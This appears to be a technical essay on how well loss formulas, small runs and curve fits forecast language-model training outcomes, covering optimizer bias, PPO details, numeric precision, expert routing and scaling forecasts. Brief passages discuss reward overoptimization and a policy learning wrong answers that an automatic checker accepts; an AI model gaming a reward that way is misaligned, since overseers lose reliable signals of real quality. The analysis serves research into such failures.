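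Suppose a linear classifier starts with weights w = (0, 0) and trains on two examples, (2, 1) with a positive label and (−2, −1) with a negative one. Multiplying each example by its label gives (2, 1) both times, so gradient descent always moves w along (2, 1). Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. This cancels the factor of two between the gradients, so both weights grow equally and w points along (1, 1). Both optimizers produce classifiers that label the training examples correctly, and both losses tend to zero. But a new input, (1, −1.5), scores 0.5 with weights (2, 1) and −0.5 with weights (1, 1), so the two classifiers label it differently.

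Theory can sometimes predict what the loss leaves undetermined, but a real run may stop far from the limit. If gradient descent with a step size of 1 starts from w = (0, 3) instead, the weights after a million steps are about (5.0, 5.5). The loss is then 0.0000002, yet the classifier still labels (1, −1.5) negative. The label would change to the one the theorem predicts only after about 10²⁰ steps.

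Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes over its data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, even though the error rate on those images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The held-out loss rose because the growing weights increased the loss on each image the classifier still got wrong.

Later work found that small details of the optimizer can change the limit:

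| Optimizer | Limit on separable data |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Largest margin for a fixed sum of squared weights |
| Adam on the full dataset | Largest margin for a fixed largest weight |
| Adam with a stability constant | Same as gradient descent |
| Adam on one example at a time | Depends on the data |
| Muon, exact version | Largest margin for a fixed largest singular value |
| Muon, practical version | Same as gradient descent |

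Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved the result for Adam when each step uses the full dataset. Programs usually add a constant of about 10⁻⁸ to Adam's denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, the denominator hardly changes and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues leave the constant out because people seldom train long enough for the gradients to become that small.

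Batch size matters because Adam squares each batch's gradient. Suppose two examples give gradients of 3 and −1 for one weight, and 1 and 1 for another. The average gradient is 1 for both weights, so Adam on the full dataset moves them equally. If Adam processes one example at a time, the squared gradients average 5 and 1, and the first weight moves about 45% as far as the second. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed datasets on which this version of Adam has the same limit as gradient descent.

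Muon is a newer optimizer that treats the weights as matrices. Its exact version sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient matrix to 1, so a diagonal gradient matrix with entries 2 and 1 becomes one with entries 1 and 1. This is slow for large matrices, so the usual implementation approximates it with five rounds of a polynomial. It also adds a constant of 10⁻⁷ to a denominator. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that, with these changes, training approaches the same limit as gradient descent instead of the limit of exact Muon. Removing the constant but keeping a fixed number of rounds can lead to a limit that differs from both.

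The proof has little bearing on ordinary training runs. For the logistic loss with examples of norm 1, it requires a step size below about 10⁻⁹ at Muon's default settings. It also covers only linear classifiers, so you can't use it to predict what replacing Adam with Muon would do to a GRPO run.

### How much of PPO's advantage came from its loss

GRPO takes its clip from PPO, which grew out of an older method, TRPO. TRPO explicitly limits the KL divergence between successive policies, while PPO clips probability ratios in the loss. PPO did better than TRPO on simulated robots, and people generally credited the clip.

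*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identified nine further choices in the standard PPO program that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. The program clipped changes in the value estimates, scaled the rewards, initialized the network in a special way and gradually lowered Adam's learning rate. It also clipped rewards, observations and gradients, normalized the observations, and used a particular activation function. Engstrom and colleagues tested every on-off combination of the first four choices and found that reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate each had a large effect.

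They then trained at least 80 agents for each method and task, with these average rewards:

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra choices | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with similar extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the clip, best extras | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The extras mattered a great deal, but no single percentage describes their share of PPO's advantage over TRPO, because their effect depends on the method and the task. On Walker2d, PPO with the extras beat TRPO by 501 points, while PPO without them scored 56 points below TRPO. That comparison suggests the extras explain the whole advantage, but adding them to TRPO gained only 259 points, about half of it. On Humanoid, adding them to TRPO gained 444 points, twice PPO's advantage over TRPO on that task.

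The formula helps explain why the clip mattered less than people thought. As in GRPO, the clip has no effect on the first update after sampling, and it never pulls a ratio back once the ratio passes the limit. How far the policy moves therefore depends heavily on the optimizer. In training, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit. With the same clipped objective, the KL divergence between successive policies kept rising when PPO lacked the extras, but peaked and then fell when it had them.

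*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that PPO without the clip performs indistinguishably from the full method. This claim is too strong for Walker2d, where PPO without the clip scored 425 points lower than the full method and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The survey also describes later work that found 37 implementation details necessary to reproduce PPO on Atari games.

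According to the survey, the most consequential detail is how the program treats an episode that reaches a time limit. Suppose an agent balances a pole, earns 1 per step, never fails, and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. The true value of continuing is 100. If the program treats the time limit as a failure, it sets that value to 0, so the learning target for the last step is 1 when it should be 100. The formula for the target is the same in both cases, and the error comes from a flag that the environment passes to the training loop.

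### Variation between seeds

Two runs of the same program can also differ by chance. The random seed affects the initial weights of a new network, the order of the data, and the actions or tokens the policy samples.

The confidence intervals in Engstrom and colleagues' results can be used to estimate roughly how much single runs vary. If they trained exactly 80 agents per method, the rewards of single agents on Walker2d had a standard deviation of about 610 for PPO and 370 for TRPO. PPO's average lead of 501 is smaller than the typical difference between two PPO runs. If the rewards follow a bell curve, a TRPO agent would score higher than a PPO agent about a quarter of the time. Averaging five agents per method would reduce this to about 6%. On Humanoid, PPO would score higher in about 98% of single-run comparisons. The number of seeds needed to compare two methods therefore depends on the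 task as well as the size of the difference.

Sygkounas and colleagues ran their search for update rules twice with each of two language models, using different seeds. The best rule's final score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was between 0.65 and 0.69 when GPT-5.2 wrote the rules, and between 0.37 and 0.47 when Claude 4.5 Opus did. The gap between models was clearly larger than the gap between seeds, though two searches per model is a small sample.

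The scoring method counts only the best result from each run, so an agent that learns and then loses its ability scores as well as one that keeps it. The search held the optimizer fixed, so it compared rules only under that optimizer.

### Two programs for one policy

PPO and GRPO need the probabilities of sampled actions under the policy that generated them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists storing these probabilities among the implementation details that matter for PPO. Getting them right is difficult in language-model training because one program usually generates the responses and another computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic differently, so rounding can lead them to different probabilities for the same response.

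Most developers store numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16, which can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Suppose a program adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003. If it starts with 1 + 0.003, the result rounds to 1, and adding the other 0.003 gives 1 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the sum is 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. FP16, an older 16-bit format, has finer steps but covers a smaller range of sizes. In FP16, both orders give about 1.0059.

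Small differences add up over a long response. If the two programs' log-probabilities differ by a random 0.01 per token, the typical difference is 0.1 over 100 tokens and 1 over 10,000. A difference of 1 means that one program gives the response about 2.7 times the probability that the other does.

These differences bias the gradient. Suppose the training program gives two right answers a probability of 0.4 each and a wrong one 0.2, but the generating program samples them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.2. The average push on each right answer's logit should be 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, but the actual values are 0.10 and 0.06, so training favours one right answer over an equally good one. This bias isn't visible in the loss code, because GRPO implementations usually compute both π and π_old with the training program. Their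 ratio is therefore exactly 1 at the first update, even though the generating program sampled the responses with different probabilities.

You can correct the bias by weighting each response's contribution by its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the generating program. In the example, the weights are 0.8 and 1.33, which restore both pushes to 0.08. But over thousands of tokens, these weights can become extremely large or small, so programs cap them or discard responses whose weights are too large.

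Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tested how much this matters. They kept 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved in 20–80% of 40 attempts. Since the model could already solve each of them sometimes, a sound training method should bring it to nearly 100% accuracy on these same problems.

With BF16, GRPO without the division by length peaked at 73% accuracy in one training library and 84% in another, then got worse. Correcting each token separately raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. Correcting whole responses prevented the collapse, but learning was slow and accuracy stopped at 95%. When Qi and colleagues switched both programs to FP16 without changing the loss, accuracy reached 99%. Scores on AIME 2024 were 39% with FP16 and 34% with the whole-response correction in BF16.

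The 11-point gap between the two libraries is large for a loss that is nominally the same. Qi and colleagues attribute such differences to how the libraries distribute computation across GPUs. They had also found and fixed a bug in one library's version of the loss.

The measured mismatch between the two programs' token probabilities was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16. Yet before training, the model scored about equally well in either format, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem. In runs that collapsed, the mismatch grew beforehand, so developers might be able to use it as a warning sign. For some tokens, one program's probability approached 1 while the other's approached 0, although both used the same weights.

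In another test, Qi and colleagues kept BF16 for training but had the generating program use a 32-bit format. Training became stable, which supports the explanation that the mismatch causes the collapse, but generation took nearly three times as long. FP16 also trained more stably than BF16 on a 14-billion-parameter model and on a model from a different family.

### Models that switch experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. A tiny change in the router's scores can replace one expert with another, so the token's probability can change sharply.

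Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that after each update to the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts the model used for the same response were different. GRPO didn't converge properly unless the program recorded which experts the old policy had used and made the new policy reuse them when computing the ratios. This technique, routing replay, takes extra memory and communication.

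Zheng and colleagues proposed GSPO to avoid this problem. Suppose a change of expert makes a token five times as probable. If the token belongs to a wrong answer, GRPO pushes it down five times as hard, because the clip doesn't limit ratios above 1 when the advantage is negative. GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole response and gives every token that weight. In a 1,000-token response where the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the ratio rises only to 5^(1/1000) ≈ 1.0016.

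But 1.0016 is well above GSPO's upper limit of 1.0004, so if the answer were right, GSPO would drop all 1,000 tokens. This helps explain why GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO. Zheng and colleagues report that, despite clipping more tokens, GSPO learned faster than GRPO with routing replay for the same amount of computation, and did not need routing replay itself.

"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" attributes GRPO's instability to the loss and calls its objective "ill-posed", because each token's ratio rests on a single sample. Qi and colleagues attribute the instability to numerical precision. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, and found that FP16 was more stable than BF16 with three losses. But all three losses included a correction for the mismatch between the training and inference programs, so the results don't show that plain GRPO would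 work on this model in FP16. Better precision reduces the differences between two programs running the same weights, but an update changes the weights, so it can still change which experts the router picks. Each explanation probably accounts for part of the problem.

*Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately changes the routing by making the model try additional experts while it generates responses, to get more varied answers. The training program then has to replay those choices, because the router would not normally make them.

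### Can better engineering make the loss predictive again?

You could reply that these are faults, and that once engineers fix them, a reader can again predict the outcome from the loss. Qi and colleagues' results give this reply substantial support. With FP16, the differences between the losses they tested almost disappeared, and a simple policy gradient with an importance weight did better than any of the more elaborate losses did with BF16. A reader could have predicted this from the formulas, since correcting a mismatch should make little difference when there is hardly any. The wrong KL gradient and the division by length in PPO programs are also faults that a reader can find by comparing the code with the formula.

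However, their main test measured accuracy on training problems that the model could already sometimes solve. It shows that the losses can all reach the same score, which is much easier to predict than how the resulting models would differ in the length and variety of their answers or in their performance on new problems.

The extras in PPO, such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate, are hard to dismiss as faults. They are deliberate choices, and removing them to leave only the published loss made the agents worse. The choice of optimizer isn't a fault either. Gradient descent and Adam both work as intended on the two-point example, and nothing in the logistic loss makes either classifier the correct one.

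A fix can also have unintended effects. GSPO made mixture-of-experts training more stable, but Liu, Yin and colleagues found that it made another model's answers much shorter. FP16 has a drawback too, because very small gradients round to zero. Programs avoid this by multiplying the loss by a large number and dividing the gradients by it afterwards, and they must lower that number whenever a gradient becomes too large for the format. Qi and colleagues expect this scaling to be harder for extremely large models, and note that developers may move to 8-bit formats to save computation. Those formats are less precise than FP16, so the mismatch could return without any change to the loss.

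## How well small runs and cheap checks forecast a large run

A short training run includes the real data, starting model and optimizer, as well as rounding errors that nobody can find by reading the loss function. A developer who can't work out a result from the code may therefore still be able to forecast it from small experiments.

### Checks in order of cost

| Check | Rough cost | What it can catch |
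|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Seconds | Code that crashes, returns the wrong shape or passes no gradient to the policy |
| Plotting the loss and its slope | Minutes | A slope that points the wrong way, vanishes or never shrinks |
| Solving a toy problem exactly | Hours of someone's time | An optimum in the wrong place, or a penalty with the wrong gradient |
| Short run on a small model | About 1 GPU-hour | Early collapse, runaway length, faults in the training program |
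| Extrapolating from longer runs | Thousands of GPU-hours | A low ceiling or slow progress |

The first three checks use only the code and some made-up numbers, so they can't reveal anything about the data or the starting model. Code that fails a unit test won't train, but a loss with a worrying plot may still work. GPT-4's LRML passed Lu and colleagues' unit tests and starts with a slope in the wrong direction, yet it did slightly better than DPO. A worrying plot is therefore a better reason to train a small model next than to discard the loss.

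A toy problem can give exact numbers. GX-Chen and colleagues calculated the β at which a policy's preference would switch, but they confirmed it on a problem with only 100 possible answers. A short training run is the first check that can surprise someone who fully understands the formula. POISE used short runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose between GRPO variants, but choosing one for a larger model or a longer run still requires extrapolation.

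### Extrapolating a reinforcement learning run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing whether the early part of a run predicts the rest. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and held back 1,000 problems from the same dataset. Every 100 steps they measured the pass rate, which is the share of correct answers over 16 attempts at each held-back problem. They then fitted this curve:

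```
R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)
```

C is the compute used so far, R_0 is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, for example, the model has made 90% of its gain when compute reaches three times C_mid. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because early scores often don't follow the curve.

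The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fit to the first 50,000 gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half of the run followed that curve closely. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse when fit to the same points. It predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. A much larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama-4 Scout, also followed its forecast from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

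These forecasts were less risky than the amounts of compute suggest. With the fitted values for the largest run (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. Even from a starting pass rate of zero, the second half would have added only about 3 points. For Scout, the same calculation gives at most 6 points. A forecast of no further change would also have been close. Still, it is useful to know that doubling the compute will add so little, and the run could have collapsed but didn't.

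### Which choices changed the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues started with a recipe much like GRPO without its KL term and changed one thing at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Replacing the DAPO loss with GSPO or CISPO raised the fitted ceiling substantially. CISPO caps the weight of a token whose ratio has grown too large, whereas GRPO's clip can remove that token's gradient. Computing the network's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

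They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings were all within 0.02 of each other, about as much as they varied between repeats of the same recipe. Going back to the DAPO loss mainly made training slower, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77, although switching away from it had raised the ceiling in the earlier recipe. The 32-bit layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under ScaleRL, but it still helped Scout.

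Dividing the advantages by each group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all gave similar results, although Liu, Chen and colleagues regard the first option as a bias and several POISE rationales depend on it. By contrast, adjusting the upper clipping limit in the DAPO loss, a single number, changed the performance ceiling.

Larger models, longer answers and larger batches all raised the ceiling, but the last two slowed early progress. The fitted curves for two batch sizes show what that does to a comparison. Suppose both runs start at a pass rate of 0.30:

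| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

A developer who compared scores at 16,000 GPU-hours would pick the smaller batch, but the larger one overtakes it at about 38,000 GPU-hours. Fitting the curves is meant to reveal this earlier by estimating the highest score each run can reach separately from how fast it improves.

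### What the curve leaves out

The forecasting curve cannot represent a collapse. Khatri and colleagues' version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. GSPO runs sometimes diverged partway through, and with Scout, returning to an earlier checkpoint didn't help. The forecasts worked for recipes that stayed stable, but a developer doesn't know in advance which ones will. The share of answers cut off at the length limit was a better warning sign. Training usually became unstable when that share reached 10–15%.

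The curve also predicts only the pass rate on problems like those in training. Runs with small batches stopped improving on other benchmarks while the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising. The curve doesn't show whether answers are getting longer or more alike. If the policy learned to write wrong answers that the automatic checker accepts, the pass rate would rise just as it does for correct ones.

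Entropy doesn't reliably predict benchmark scores, contrary to a proposal by Cui and colleagues. Khatri and colleagues found nearly identical entropy at each step in two runs with different batch sizes, but one run did much better on benchmarks throughout.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the curve on benchmarks outside the training data. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, once on mathematics alone and once with coding problems added. They fitted the curve to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics benchmarks but much less so for coding and planning.

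They also fitted a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Over the first 200 steps the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. If B = 1, for example, the S-shaped curve has made 66.7% of its gain at twice C_mid, and a straight line through the midpoint with the same slope gives 67.3%. At 16 times C_mid, the curve gives 94% and the line 119%. In the extra steps, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the line, but the run with added coding problems levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. A close fit to the early points therefore didn't show which forecast to believe.

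*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also notes that the ceiling can't be identified reliably unless the run is long enough to approach it. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) is more positive, because its fits stayed stable without the last 30% of the data and its estimated ceiling varied by only 1.1% when half of the points were dropped at random. It still calls the fitted curves "not a substitute for real long-running performance". Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found its forecasts accurate at 10 to 100 times the compute used for fitting. In the game Craftax, however, no single straight line fit the best score at each amount of compute across all of training.

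A rising accuracy curve can hide other changes in a model, as Cheng and colleagues' models show. After training on mathematics, their Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different solution strategies per question on a set of 240 questions, down from 3.24 before training. Its accuracy on single attempts often rose while the share of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts fell, though both rose on one planning task, BoxNet. Gemma-3-12B, trained on the same mathematics problems, moved in the opposite direction from Qwen on many tasks outside mathematics.

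### Quality that rises and then falls

True quality can fall when a policy learns from a flawed reward model, and an S-shaped curve cannot represent that decline. Gao and colleagues studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive to collect, they used one reward model as the "gold standard", trained other reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against those models.

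They found that the gold reward depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the two, the fitted formulas are:

```
choosing the best of n samples:  R(d) = d·(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning:          R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)
```

The constants a and b must come from experiments. The first formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a = 1 and b = 0.4, reinforcement learning gives its best policy at a KL divergence of about 20, with a gold reward of 1.79. At 100 the reward has dropped to 0.79, and at 148 the policy is no better than when it started. For any a and b, reinforcement learning loses its whole gain by the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, though the imitation reward can keep rising throughout.

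The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so small experiments could forecast larger ones. In the same experiments, a KL penalty could limit how far the policy moved. At a given distance, the penalty raised the imitation reward but didn't measurably improve the gold reward.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same decline under DPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). In place of the gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well for DPO and related losses, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Adding a length correction to the loss didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. DPO's code contains neither a reward model nor a KL divergence, so a reader can't use it to calculate where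 quality will peak.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for it. Before training, a developer would want to know how far a policy can safely move given the amount of data used to train the reward model. The paper argues that earlier work usually took the reward model as given and did not examine this.

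### Rankings that change with model size

A forecast doesn't have to get the score right if it gets the order right. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested whether the order of several losses holds across model sizes, in about 240 runs that took some 235 GPU-hours altogether. The models came from the Qwen 2.5 family, and the scores are percentages on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark:

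| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO ranked last among the three methods compared at every size up to 3 billion parameters, but first at 7 billion. The largest models used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. LoRA hardly changed the results at 3 billion, so it probably doesn't explain the reversal.

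The reversal in ranking mostly reflects how reliably the models formatted their answers. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when answers had to follow a set format and 62.9% when they could take any format. At 7 billion parameters, accepting any format would lower SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raise that of supervised training by 3.9, shrinking SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to 0.6.

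SimPO's settings may also have hurt its results. Li used β = 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, but SimPO multiplies β by an average over tokens, while DPO multiplies it by a sum. To reach Li's margin of 0.5, SimPO would need to make the preferred answer's tokens about 150 times as likely as the rejected one's, on average. Until then, the slope of its loss falls only from 0.62 to 0.50 of its maximum, so the loss keeps driving the two likelihoods apart almost as strongly as at the start.

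Li also trained 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. None was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains, which is a little too strong, because ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO and five seeds were too few to tell whether that was luck after correcting for so many comparisons.

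Untuned settings can distort any small-scale comparison. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found this for pretraining in *Small-Scale Experiments*, where they tried random settings, such as different learning rates, on models of several sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. If two losses get four tries each on a tiny model, one may win only because its tries happened to include a good setting.

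Models of up to 34 million parameters, trained with 256 settings at each size, gave an accurate forecast for a model of 268 million. With four settings at each size, no trend was visible. Running many settings takes less compute than it might seem, because 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters use about as much as one run at a billion. But forecasts for much larger models varied widely depending on which runs were sampled. When Lourie and colleagues compared two network designs, the one predicted to do better at very large sizes depended on whether they assumed that both would eventually reach the same loss.

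Even with tuning, the option that works better in a small run can work worse in a larger one. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared how many times to repeat a small dataset. A model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions than with 24, but one with 80 million did clearly better with 24. More precise measurements on the smaller model wouldn't have revealed this, because the effect of repetition changed with model size.

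### Calculating the path instead

A theory of training could in principle predict when such changes will happen. The most precise attempt so far is central flows, which average out gradient descent's oscillations. A small example shows why those oscillations don't keep growing. Take the loss ½yx², where y is the curvature in the x direction, and use a learning rate of 0.1. When y is above 20, each step overshoots x = 0 by more than the last. If y = 21 and x = 1, the first step multiplies x by −1.1. But the slope with respect to y is ½x², which is positive for either sign of x, so every step also lowers y. After ten steps y is below 20, and the size of x starts to shrink.

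In a real network, other forces usually push the curvature back up, so it hovers around the threshold. The central flow replaces the flipping with a steady push against curvature, just strong enough to hold it there. This push acts like a regularizer that isn't in the loss, and its strength depends on the learning rate.

Cohen and colleagues tested their full-dataset equations with gradient descent and versions of RMSprop, but language-model training uses small batches, momentum and usually Adam. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) cites separate studies of each, so researchers are extending the theory to these settings. GRPO adds another difficulty because its loss changes with every round of sampling.

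### Giving a forecaster the code and the start of the run

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with the run's settings, a description and excerpts of the code. They then asked the models to predict the rest of the curve. On their scale, 0 means the forecast was no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it was perfect.

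On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.62, so access to the code gave little advantage. Reinforcement learning runs were harder to predict. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 on them, while the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison scored 0.13. Claude Opus 5 still scored 0.33 without the description and code, so most of its lead did not depend on them. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs helped more, cutting its error on loss curves by 39%.

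One experiment more strongly supports reading the code to forecast a run. Zhao and colleagues trained small models with and without a code change that froze the vectors representing each token partway through training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 saw the training curves only up to a point before the change took effect. Both picked the better run in all 36 pairs, while choosing whichever run was ahead at that point was right in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116. But all 36 pairs tested the same edit with different seeds and settings, and it isn't hard to guess that freezing part of a network will hurt, though predicting by how much is harder.

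The forecasts were also useful for deciding which pretraining runs to continue. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using them worked no better than continuing the run that was already ahead. Predicting failures was harder still. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, language models given the code and settings predicted 36% of failures, and a simple statistical model given only the curves predicted 41%.
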